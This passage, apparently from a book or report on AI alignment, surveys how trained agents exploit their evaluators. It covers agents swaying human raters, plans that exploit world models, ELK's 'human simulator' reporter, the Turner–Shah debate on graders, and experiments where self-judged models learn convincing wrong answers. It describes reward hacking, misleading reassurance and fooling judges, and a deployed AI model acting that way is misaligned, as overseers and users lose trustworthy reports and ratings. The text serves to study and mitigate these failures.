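Suppose an agent learns in the first round to open every repair plan with a reassuring summary. The evaluator gives one such plan an 8, but it is worth a 5, which is what the engineer would have given it after a careful reading. Retraining should remove this 3-point prediction error. But when the engineer rates a batch of these plans for the next round, the summaries mislead her too, and she gives the plan an 8. The new evaluator correctly predicts her rating. The plan is still overrated by 3 points, but the error is now entirely human, so more ratings from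 her will reinforce it.

This can happen without the agent planning to influence anyone. The evaluator is frozen during a round, so training gives the agent no direct reward for changing the engineer's mind. But outputs that impress her raise the scores of similar outputs in the next round, and training then makes them more common. Restarting the policy does not break this loop, because the evaluator has already learned from the influenced ratings. Training the evaluator on all past comparisons, the method that worked best for Wolf and colleagues, keeps those ratings in its training data permanently. An agent that expected later rounds and cared about their outcome would also have a reason to influence the ratings deliberately.

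Designers can reduce the exposure by limiting what raters see. A rater whose only contact with the agent is reading plans in a closed review is safe from anything the agent does in the world, but not from a misleading text. Designers can also collect fewer ratings. Christiano's scheme of rare consultations does this, but it collects only about ten ratings per million decisions, a hundredth of the number of comparisons that Wolf and colleagues used in a single round.

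## Evaluating with the agent's own world model

An evaluator can also draw on what the agent knows. In the pier example, the engineer doesn't know that the bolts corrode in seawater, but the agent's world model may include that fact. A designer can split evaluation so that the agent's world model predicts a plan's outcome and the human model rates how good that outcome would be.

Using the agent's own world model to predict outcomes is an attractive reply to the argument from the capability gap because the predictions improve whenever the agent does. The human model no longer has to check whether a load calculation is sound and only has to estimate whether people would want the resulting pier. But this division of work requires the agent's predictions to stay accurate for the plans its search selects, and it requires someone to translate the predicted outcome into terms the human model can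 evaluate.

### Predicting an outcome and valuing it

Suppose a plan a can lead to several outcomes o. The split evaluator scores the plan by

E(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

where P(o | a) is the probability that the agent's world model gives to an outcome, V(o) is the mark that the human model gives it, and the sum runs over all the outcomes.

The engineer would give a 9 to a pier that lasts thirty years and a 1 to a pier that fails within five. She is certain that the pier with the wrong bolts will last, so a model of her whole judgment gives the plan a 9. The agent's world model covers corrosion and gives the pier a one in eight chance of lasting. The split evaluator therefore scores the plan at 1/8 × 9 + 7/8 × 1 = 2, which is its true worth. This corrects the factual error without anyone teaching the engineer or her model about alloys.

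A plan might replace the pier's ramp with steps, so that people in wheelchairs can no longer reach the ferry. The world model predicts this correctly, and the description of the outcome includes it. The engineer thinks of a pier as a structure and gives access almost no weight, so she would give the outcome a 9, though it is worth a 4. An accurate model of her would also give it a 9, so the plan is overrated by 5 points with or without the split.

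The two cases divide the human error, H − W, once more. Write H* for the mark the engineer would give if she knew what the plan would bring about:

H − W = (H − H*) + (H* − W)

The sum is 7 + 0 for the bolts and 0 + 5 for the ramp. An accurate world model removes the first term but not the second. More time to think might reduce the second term, if it would lead the engineer to see that access matters.

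A more capable agent can also make outcomes harder to value. The engineer's opinions about piers come from piers she has seen. An agent with more options can bring about outcomes that nobody has experienced, and the human model then has to extrapolate its valuations, as it did its ratings for the floating pier. The search will favour whichever of these outcomes V overrates most. Separating prediction from valuation therefore leaves the agent fewer errors to exploit than relying on the engineer's whole judgment would, but it doesn't remove the errors in V.

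### Plans that exploit the world model

The prediction step has the same weakness as any other evaluator. A search that keeps the plan with the best predicted outcome favours plans whose outcomes the world model overestimates.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) encountered this problem in *World Models*, an early demonstration of an agent that learns inside its own simulation. In their task, taken from the video game Doom, the agent stands in a room where monsters throw fireballs at it, and its score is the number of time steps it survives. They first trained a neural network to predict the game from recordings of random play. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the network's predictions and tested it in the real game.

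In early trials the controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from ever shooting. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved so that it faded away. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulation more random by raising a setting called temperature, so that tricks that relied on one particular prediction would often fail.

| Temperature | Average survival in the simulation | Average survival in the real game |
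|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller survived slightly fewer steps in the real game than random play, which survived 210. Exploitation explains only part of this. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters hardly shot whatever the controller did, so every policy scored too high in the simulation and the controller learned nothing from it. At 1.15, the simulation was harder than the game, and the skills the controller learned there transferred to the game. At 1.30, the simulation was so hard that the controller learned less.

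Measured by size, the controller in this experiment was less capable than the prediction network it exploited. It had about 1,100 parameters, and the network had about 1.7 million. But the controller could read the network's internal state, which gave it more information than a player of the real game has. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that this access made exploits easier to find. An agent that plans with its own world model has the same access.

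One later method, described in *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019), limits the damage by starting each simulation from a situation that really occurred and keeping it short, because errors compound. If a simulation has a 1% chance of departing from reality at each step, it has about a 90% chance of still being right after 10 steps, but only a 37% chance after 100. Short simulations are little help with long-term questions, such as whether a pier will stand for thirty years.

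Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, deal with an agent that has to learn from a fixed set of recordings. They train several prediction networks, use them to estimate how uncertain each prediction is, and subtract a penalty from the predicted reward:

penalized reward = predicted reward − λu

Here u is the estimated uncertainty and λ sets how cautious the agent is. With λ = 1, a plan with a predicted reward of 9 and an uncertainty of 4 scores 5, and loses to a plan with a predicted reward of 7 and an uncertainty of 0.5, which scores 6.5. If u is at least as large as the overestimate that prediction errors can cause, the penalized score never exceeds the reward the policy actually earns. This discount is more useful than the uniform one in the selection model because it can change which plan wins. But it protects only against errors where the estimated uncertainty is high. A search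 can still find plans for which all the networks' predictions are wrong but the estimated uncertainty is low.

Predictions have an advantage over valuations because the agent can eventually check them against what happens. If it acts on an exploit of its world model, the predicted result doesn't occur, and the agent can learn from the failure without a human rating. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent that learns this way. It alternates between acting in the real environment, updating its world model and training its policy in simulation. With the same settings, it learned more than 150 tasks, including collecting diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. This suggests that exploits of the world model need not be fatal where mistakes do little harm and show up quickly. But correction may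 come too late if a mistake takes years to show up, as a corroded bolt might, or if the plan allows only one attempt.

### Ratings after simulated consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the split to language models in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). In ordinary feedback, a person who rates a conversation as soon as it ends has to guess what will come of it, and what the assistant said influences that guess. Training on such ratings can reward an assistant for making customers expect a good result when it hasn't helped them get one. In RLHS, the rater sees a simulation of what happens next before rating the conversation.

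Suppose a customer needs a pump that works in seawater and the shop has none. One assistant tells her that the ordinary pump will do, and another admits that nothing in stock is suitable. If she rates them immediately, she might give the first a 5 and the second a 2. If she first sees a simulated month in which the pump seizes, she might give them a 1 and a 3. Her values are the same in both cases, but the simulation has replaced her own forecast, which the first assistant had corrupted.

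Liang and colleagues compared immediate and hindsight feedback for assistants that give advice on online shopping, restaurants and online courses. Language models played the users and supplied the training feedback. The researchers used two common training algorithms, one that learns from new conversations as it produces them and one that learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Assistants trained on immediate feedback overoptimized, earning higher ratings while leaving their users worse off. Hindsight feedback greatly reduced this gap between ratings and outcomes with both algorithms. In a separate study, assistants trained on hindsight feedback helped human participants achieve their goals better and left them more satisfied. These assistants also did better on general tests of truthfulness, which they had not been trained on.

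Liang and colleagues show theoretically that hindsight feedback can reduce the problem even when the simulated consequences come from the AI system's own world model. The assistant's words can change what a customer expects, but they don't make an unsuitable pump work in the simulation, so false reassurance no longer earns a better rating. This holds as long as the simulator's task is to predict. If training also rewarded the simulator for high ratings, it would learn to produce simulations full of satisfied customers, and the rater would be no better off than without hindsight.

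The experiments tested the split under favourable conditions, because a buyer is soon disappointed by a product that lacks a feature, and any buyer can recognize that disappointment. By contrast, a simulation of the pier without a ramp would show the engineer exactly what she had approved, and she would approve it again. Liang and colleagues also didn't set out to vary the capability gap, so their results don't show whether hindsight feedback keeps working as the gap between the assistant and the rater grows.

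### Translating between two sets of concepts

The formula for the split evaluator applies V, which comes from the human model, to outcomes that the agent's world model predicts. It therefore assumes that both models describe outcomes in the same terms. But a world model that learned by itself to predict the sea, the steel and the traffic may contain nothing that corresponds to a "sound pier".

Wentworth calls this difficulty the pointers problem (*The Pointers Problem*, 2020). People mostly value things they infer from observation, such as whether a friend is happy or a structure is safe, rather than what they observe directly. Statisticians call such inferred quantities *latent variables*. Wentworth claims that human values are functions of the latent variables in a human's model of the world. A designer who wants an agent to serve those values therefore has to find what, if anything, corresponds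 to those variables in the agent's model or in the world.

With a translation φ from the agent's description of an outcome to the human's, the score becomes

E(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(φ(o))

An error in φ can make the score badly wrong even if P and V are perfect. Suppose the engineer judges soundness by how many millimetres of steel remain, which is a good measure if corrosion is even. The agent's world model represents corrosion as thousands of pits of different depths. If φ translates this into an average thickness, the engineer will conclude that the pier is in good condition, although one deep pit is about to cause a collapse. An agent searching for high-scoring plans will tend to find ones that keep the average thickness high without preventing pits, because they are cheaper.

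Some human concepts may have no counterpart in a more accurate model of the world. If a person cares about one of them, the facts don't determine what the agent should preserve. Someone has to decide what the person would want after learning of the mistake, which is a question about values. These questions come up more often as the agent's predictions improve, because better predictions expose more of the mistakes in the human's understanding of the world.

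A capability gap might therefore return in the translation, φ. If more capable agents describe the world in terms further from human ones, φ will get longer and harder for a person to check as agents improve. Wentworth has also defended a more hopeful hypothesis, that many different learners will arrive at much the same concepts because the structure of the world makes certain summaries more useful. To the extent that this is true of safety, health or honesty, φ will be short, and a more capable agent may have a clearer version of the human concept.

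### What the agent knows and what a human would believe

A designer could try to learn the translation from examples. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why this may fail. In its main example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for a person to control. A prediction network forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose forecast a human likes best. One sequence leads to a theft in which someone places a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The forecast looks perfect, but the prediction network may well have kept track of both the picture and the missing diamond to produce it.

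Christiano, Cotra and Xu propose to train a second network, the *reporter*, which reads the prediction network's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People supply the training answers for cases they can judge with confidence. Training could produce a *direct translator*, which answers from the part of the internal state that tracks the diamond, or a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person who saw the footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

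| Case | Diamond | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in plain view | Present | Present | Present |
| Thief carries it past the camera | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Picture in front of the camera | Gone | Gone | Present |

Only the last case distinguishes the two reporters, and people can't supply the right answer in that case. Leaving such cases out of the training data makes the reporters indistinguishable. Including them is worse, because training then favours the human simulator. If people unknowingly mislabel 100 of 10,000 examples, the human simulator matches every label, while the direct translator matches only 99%.

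A human simulator undoes the benefit of the split. For the plan with the wrong bolts, it would report that the pier will last thirty years, because the engineer would believe that. The score would rise from 2 back to 9, even though the agent's world model contains the fact about corrosion.

Preferring the simpler reporter might seem to help, because reading off a fact should take less machinery than simulating a person. The report replies that this may hold only while the prediction network is itself fairly simple. A direct translator has to connect the network's concepts with human ones, so it can grow longer as the network's picture of the world becomes richer. Simulating a human doesn't get harder in the same way, because the human stays the same. A preference for simplicity could therefore select the honest reporter for a modest agent and the dishonest one for a very capable agent. This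 is the most specific argument in this area for an effect of the capability gap, although it concerns the gap between the agent's picture of the world and the human's, and general ability is at most a rough guide to that.

The report examines many other training strategies and describes a conceivable way for each to fail. Its standard is deliberately strict, since a strategy counts as a failure if it would fail in any plausible case, however unusual. The report therefore does not establish how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

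Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran a first test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on the Alice prompts and applied them to the Bob prompts. A probe may be able to find the right answer if the model still represents it while giving Bob's wrong one.

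The best method recovered 89% of the gap between how well the model's own output separates true from false statements in Bob's prompts and how well it does so in Alice's. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, the figure was 75%. So the models often kept the truth in a readable form while saying something else, and a probe trained on easy questions partly generalized to hard ones. But the experimenters had planted the mistakes, knew all the right answers, and asked about topics such as arithmetic, where a person and a model share the relevant concepts. The test shows that a translation can generalize, though it doesn't cover the case where the agent's knowledge goes beyond what any person can check.

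### An agent that holds the value itself

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a series of essays in 2022 that it is a mistake to have an agent search for plans that score well while its designers try to make the score harder to exploit. He calls whatever scores the plans a *grader*, even if it is a function inside the agent. He reasons that if an agent's main aim is a high output from a grader, it looks for inputs that exploit the grader's errors, whatever the grader is supposed to measure.

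Turner's objection also applies to the split evaluator. In one of his examples, an agent that is supposed to make diamonds predicts the world a century ahead, recognizes diamonds with a humanlike concept, and rates each plan by how strongly the predicted future activates that concept. The top-rated plan would fill the world with whatever activates the concept most, which is unlikely to be diamonds. The agent's knowledge doesn't prevent this, because the agent aims to activate the concept as strongly as possible, and this plan does that.

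He illustrates the alternative with two imaginary children. One child's mother makes him want above all to do what she would evaluate as working hard, while the other's makes him want to work hard. The children behave alike when they are young. As the first child comes to understand his mother better, he notices that his model of her rates a plan slightly higher if it involves spending time near the gym teacher, whom she finds attractive. Much later he discovers an argument, or even a meaningless string of symbols, that raises the rating a millionfold, and he gives up schoolwork altogether. The second child has no use for such discoveries, because he would get less work done by following a plan that fooled his mother or himself.

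The second child can still make mistakes, but Turner claims that the child doesn't seek them out. An agent that wants diamonds can predict that searching for plans that trick its own judgment would leave it with fewer diamonds, so it has a reason not to run that search. It then uses all its intelligence to avoid errors of evaluation, whereas an agent that wants a high grade would use the same intelligence to find them. On this view, this kind of agent becomes less vulnerable to the exploits in this objection as it becomes more capable.

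Turner's argument doesn't depend on a capability gap. He put the chance that designers will fail to train a grader that is secure against the agent at about 95% if the two are equally capable, and at about 90% even if the grader is reasonably smarter. These are personal estimates, but they are consistent with what happened to KataGo, which lost to a program that amateurs could beat. He also thinks the problem is mild when an agent has few options and becomes serious when its actions can be as expressive as a few paragraphs of English.

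Turner's argument is about what the agent wants, so designers can still use a grader during training. Reward shapes the agent's behaviour, but the agent need not come to care about reward itself. His later essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* makes the same distinction. It says that a grader that withstands any input is extremely hard to build, and also unnecessary because he thinks training can plausibly produce good motives without one. For the diamond case, he suggests taking a model that already knows a great deal about the world and rewarding it when it collects real diamonds.

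*Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* proposes a more direct route, which is to find a concept such as "human flourishing" in the agent's world model and attach a strong positive value to it. The essay compares this to making a person feel strongly positive about the moon. The person's plans and interests would gradually come to involve the moon, though according to the essay nobody could say exactly how. It is similarly uncertain how the change would affect the agent. The proposal also needs a solution to the pointers problem, since the designers have to pick out the right concept and the agent will act on its own version of it.

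### Slightly wrong values

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted much of Turner's criticism but not his conclusion. He argued that nearly every potentially helpful proposal he knew of uses information from people about what is good to influence which plans the agent carries out. This can go wrong in all of these proposals, since an agent scored by a grader may trick it, and an agent meant to have instilled values may acquire slightly different ones. Shah asked why the second mother's child could not end up valuing challenging work and enrolling in harder and harder courses while his grades fell.

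He described how such errors could arise. Suppose that during training the agent puts a picture of a diamond where the designers expect a real one, and they reward the agent by mistake. The agent may come to value pictures of diamonds. It will then use all its intelligence to produce pictures, and it will see nothing to correct, because it is succeeding by its own values.

Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. An evaluator that an agent searches against must give every bad plan a low score, since a single error can decide the outcome. He describes values as many separate influences on a decision, each active in some situations, which guide the search instead of being its target. One student may care a little more about grades and another a little more about learning, but both will probably do well at school. A person's liking for sweets is made up of many habits, and someone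 who lost one of them would still like sweets.

Shah agreed that losing one such influence would do little harm. He was concerned about an influence that points at the wrong thing, such as the pictures. He also argued that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only robust enough that the agent can't exploit its remaining errors. Steven Byrnes, who also works on alignment, raised a related point that brings back the pointers problem. The designer wants diamonds as the designer understands them, but the agent pursues diamonds as the agent understands them. What looks to the agent like a clever new way to make diamonds may look to the designer like an exploit. The conflict seems to disappear only if one ignores the designer. After a discussion, Turner attributed much of this disagreement to his own unclear writing and clarified that he objects to agents for which the grader's output is the main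 or only thing they optimize.

#### Searching while trying not to be fooled

Turner sketched his alternative as a short program. It starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five possible changes, predicts the consequences of each, and adopts the first that leads to more diamonds. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement. Shah pointed out that this looks like an ordinary search against a grader, with the part that counts predicted diamonds as the grader. Turner held that the program seeks diamonds and uses the count only as a guide, but he admitted that he had no exact definition of the difference and had conveyed it through examples.

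Shah thinks that considering only a few plans does not settle the matter, because one then has to ask how the agent came up with them. He also described an agent that truly values diamonds and thinks of a cheaper way to manufacture them that adds some impurities. It has to decide how impure a diamond can be and still count. The agent has no wish to be fooled, but its search for efficiency has led it to a case where its own concept of a diamond is unreliable.

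Humans are the obvious test of Turner's claim, since they hold their values directly. Wei Dai pointed out that people still fall for scams, cults and mad ideologies, some of which they invent themselves while honestly trying to answer hard questions. If a modest amount of human thought produces such errors, an agent that thinks far more might produce more of them. Turner agreed that people are vulnerable and said he now believed dangerous ideas were more common than he had thought. But he maintained that an agent that tries to avoid errors will make fewer and smaller ones than an agent that tries to find them. That comparison seems right, but it leaves open how many errors would remain.

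#### How much grading the training needs

Charles Foster, who defended Turner's side in the discussion, argued that instilling values leaves the designer with fewer tasks. A designer who wants an agent to pursue a grade has to instil that aim and also build a grader the agent can't exploit, while one who wants an agent to pursue diamonds only has to instil the aim. Shah replied that the two tasks are not separate, because instilling the right value requires rewarding the right behaviour, and that requires accurately evaluating what the agent does in training. Anyone who can evaluate that well is already most of the way to a robust grader. He acknowledged that this reasoning is loose, since an evaluation that is 80% of the way to being right might be good enough to instil values, while a grader under attack might need more than 99%.

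A grader that the agent searches against has to be safe on every plan the search could reach, while a grader used only in training has to judge just the plans the agent actually tries. An agent that makes 20 decisions with 10 options each has 10²⁰ possible plans, and a million training episodes would cover at most one in a hundred trillion of them. Early in training, the agent is also less able to produce plans that are hard to judge. Turner's approach therefore requires much less of the grader, provided that the agent's values are in place before it becomes able to fool the grader.

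But if the grader wrongly rewards even one in a thousand of those million episodes, the agent receives a thousand wrong rewards. These might do little if they are spread over unrelated mistakes, but they could be enough to establish a single mistake if they all reward it. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, exploits took hold after a few hundred rewards. The policies in Wang's experiment likewise learned to give confident wrong solutions because a frozen judge accepted them, and this could happen without the policies wanting a high score. An agent's motives can't protect it from a flawed evaluator during training, because the evaluator's rewards are still shaping those motives.

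Designers could check the result if they could read an agent's motives directly. Foster and Shah both saw promise in tools that show why an agent prefers a plan, and Shah counted such an explanation as a form of evaluation. It would let a person approve a plan because the agent chose it for good reasons, even if the plan was too complicated to follow. Foster thought these tools would help more with instilled values, since they could be used during training, whereas an agent that wants high grades needs supervision for as long as it runs. He still agreed with Shah that instilled values are not obviously better. Neither side had an experiment that trained both kinds of agent and compared them.

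## When agent and evaluator are the same model

If the capability gap caused exploits, a model that scores its own outputs should be safe from them. The agent and evaluator have the same size, training and knowledge, so the agent can't use a fact the evaluator lacks. Premise 4, that a less capable evaluator can't detect the agent's faults, doesn't apply either. Developers often use self-scoring because a model can learn from its own scores without human labels. Self-scoring goes further than evaluating with the agent's own world model, since the same model also determines which outputs are good.

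Early evidence came from self-refinement, in which a language model repeatedly revises a text using its own feedback. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to both judge and revise 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, GPT-3.5 scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric, suggested changes, and then rewrote the essay. Its scores for the original essays were similar to those of human raters, but they then rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round.

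The inflation depended on what the judge had read. When GPT-3.5 scored the same essays without seeing the earlier drafts and feedback, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The difference between its scores and the human ones also became statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. GPT-4, which is stronger in both roles, inflated its scores less. Both models are now old, and essay quality is partly a matter of taste. But Pan, He and colleagues kept author and judge equally capable throughout, and the inflation still varied with the context they shared.

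### Training a model on its own verdicts

In the main experiment of Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 math problems from GSM8K and judged whether each was right, without access to the correct answers. Zhou then used direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer accepted answers over rejected answers to the same problem. After two such rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers to 1,319 held-out problems, up from 72% before training, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

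Zhou deliberately kept the agent's accuracy low by making it reply in a fixed format with its thinking mode switched off. The same model solved 93% of the problems when it worked them out itself as a judge. By this measure, the evaluator was far better at the task than the agent, even though they had the same parameters. The agent still found answers that fooled the evaluator, but the ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens, perhaps 200 words, so it may have been unable to use much of its ability while grading.

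A control experiment rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the difference between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy hardly changed. When the judge's verdict was the reward, acceptance rose by 14 points and accuracy did not rise. Since the training method was the same in both cases, the reward caused the inflation in acceptance.

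Training made the agent's wrong answers more convincing, rather than only making the model a more lenient judge. A frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards, although their number barely changed. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average, and tidy apart from their faulty arithmetic. They resembled the fluent but wrong solutions that the separate frozen judges accepted in Wang's experiment.

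The result also depended partly on chance. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the judge's acceptance rate rose sharply in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

### Why a more accurate agent leaves less to exploit

For an evaluator that only accepts or rejects, average overrating is the acceptance rate minus accuracy. Let a be the agent's accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f its false-positive rate. Then

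acceptance rate = at + (1 − a)f

average overrating = (1 − a)f − a(1 − t)

The first term counts wrong answers the judge accepts, and the second subtracts correct answers it rejects. Since neither t nor f can exceed 1, average overrating can't exceed 1 − a.

An agent with an accuracy of 0.2 can be overrated by at most 0.8, the share of its answers that are wrong. If the judge accepts every correct answer and 90% of the wrong ones, the overrating is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. With the same judge and an accuracy of 0.9, it is only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The judge accepts the same share of wrong answers in both cases, but the more accurate agent produces fewer of them.

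Zhou trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on their own verdicts and tested them on 128 problems. The last column is 1 minus the accuracy after training.

| Parameters | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Acceptance after | Average overrating | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.180 | 0.159 | 0.794 | 0.635 | 0.841 |
| 4B | 0.305 | 0.299 | 0.909 | 0.609 | 0.701 |
| 8B | 0.320 | 0.331 | 0.951 | 0.620 | 0.669 |
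| 14B | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.922 | 0.531 | 0.609 |

Making the agent and evaluator larger together did not remove the exploit. Overrating was lowest for the largest model, but mainly because that model made fewer mistakes. The smallest model reached 76% of the maximum possible overrating, and the other three reached between 87% and 93%.

Letting the agent reason helped more. In a single run on a related set of problems, the 4-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 0.84 before training, and its overrating after training was only 0.09. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, so it remained easy to fool.

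The limit of 1 − a follows from arithmetic, because a judge can accept at most all the answers. It offers little protection if people give a more capable agent harder tasks, on which its accuracy is low again. It also counts every wrong answer equally. If an agent designs ten piers and nine are sound, average overrating can't exceed 0.1, even though the tenth pier may collapse.

### Other judges accept the same answers

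One precaution is to use a different model as the judge. Zhou gave the 4-billion-parameter agent's answers to several other judges that were not used in its training. The table shows their false-positive rates in one run.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (same model as the agent) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
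| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

The agent had learned to fool its own judge, but its wrong answers also became more convincing to models from other developers and to one with 3.5 times as many parameters, so they may not have relied on a quirk of one network. If all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, an agent that learns to produce answers that look plausible to one judge will also convince the others.

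Requiring several judges to agree helps less than it seems to, for the same reason. After training, the three-model panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers, compared with the 47% expected if the judges' mistakes had been independent. When Zhou used the panel's joint verdict as the reward, its false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%. A 14-billion-parameter judge not used in the reward went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%.

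A model may also be biased when judging its own work. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei et al., 2025) found that models that solve problems better also judge answers better. But on competition mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-72B got wrong and another model got right, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer 86% of the time. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) tested whether general unreliability, rather than favouritism, could explain such results. When the judge's own wrong answer was replaced with an equally wrong answer from another model, the judge often preferred that one too. On average, general unreliability accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier experiments had measured.

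Judges therefore seem to be least reliable on questions they would get wrong themselves. If the agent is the same model and works under the same conditions, it makes most of its mistakes on those questions, so equal capability does not help the evaluator catch them.

### Committing to an answer first

In Zhou's main experiment, the judge could solve most of the problems on which it accepted wrong answers. When told to solve each problem itself before scoring, and to reject the answer if uncertain, it still had a false-positive rate of 0.719. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing, and counted the agent's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 0.012, or about one acceptance among the wrong answers to 128 problems. The judge could see the agent's answer in both cases.

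Zhou concludes that seeing an answer had biased the judge's own calculation, and that committing to an answer first prevents this. The remedy also worked as a training reward when the judge solved each problem without ever seeing the agent's answer. Over three runs, that judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The reward prevented the exploit but left the agent's accuracy at mathematics roughly unchanged. A similar judge prevented the inflation in the Gemma experiment, but it had reasoning switched on and could write 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge. The extra reasoning may explain part of that improvement.

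If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the agent's, the judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. It must therefore have solved the problem incorrectly, which gives

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's solving accuracy

With a solving accuracy of 0.93, the limit is 0.07. The measured rate of 0.012 is lower because two solvers who are both wrong often give different answers. The rate of 0.719 is far above the limit, so a judge told to solve the problem itself evidently did not do so independently.

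The accuracy in this formula is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the agent gets wrong, which may be lower than its overall accuracy. Suppose a judge solves 930 of 1,000 problems. If the agent gets 800 wrong, the judge can fail on at most 70 of those, or about 9%. If the agent gets only 100 wrong, the judge could still fail on 70 of them, or 70%. The false-positive rate can therefore be much higher for the better agent, but the wrong answers that the judge accepts can make up at most 7% of all answers in either case.

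### A vote among the model's own answers

Another form of self-evaluation uses a vote to decide which answer is correct. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model answer each problem 32 times, treated the most common answer as correct, and rewarded every attempt that agreed with it. Unlike in Zhou's experiment, agent and evaluator worked under identical conditions, because the attempts being scored also supplied the votes.

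On two of the three training datasets, the model's best results were about as good as those from training with the correct answers. On the third, which was harder, accuracy on separate test problems rose for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as agreement between the model's attempts rose sharply. The model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller model that learned to answer 0 to science questions. In one case, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer.

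A vote lacks the independence that made committing first effective, because the agent's own attempts determine the reference answer. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 41, but a model answers 31 in 45% of its attempts and 41 in 40%. With enough attempts, 31 nearly always wins the vote, so training makes it more common and 41 rarer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on such a reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is right. Voting can still help when the most common answer is usually correct, but according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is unsettled when training without labels works.

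### Errors that models share

Committing first gives less protection if the agent and the judge tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even when they came from different companies.

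Suppose a judge fails on half of the questions that an agent gets wrong. If the two choose independently among three equally tempting wrong options, the judge accepts 17% of the agent's wrong answers. If they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both fail, it accepts 30%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At that rate, the judge would accept 44%. A majority vote of 15 models in that study was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models should make the same mistake less often on problems with open-ended numerical answers, because there are more possible wrong answers.

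Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are by comparing their agreement with what chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were unrelated. For example, two models that each answer half of a set of four-option questions correctly should agree on a third of them. If they agree on 60%, their similarity is 0.4. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

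Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were correct. All nine tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and this held after the researchers controlled for the scored models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Qwen model answered 41% correctly and the Llama model 51%.

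Among 130 models, the more accurate ones also made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, replacing an evaluator with a more capable one will remove many of its errors, but the remaining errors will be more likely to match the agent's. The evidence is correlational, and the similarity measure relies on multiple-choice questions.

A good model of a person might share fewer mistakes with the agent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading language models, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Both figures fit the earlier suspicion that experiments with LLM judges exaggerate how easy a human evaluator is to exploit, though neither compares people's errors with models' errors.

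### Tasks the judge cannot solve

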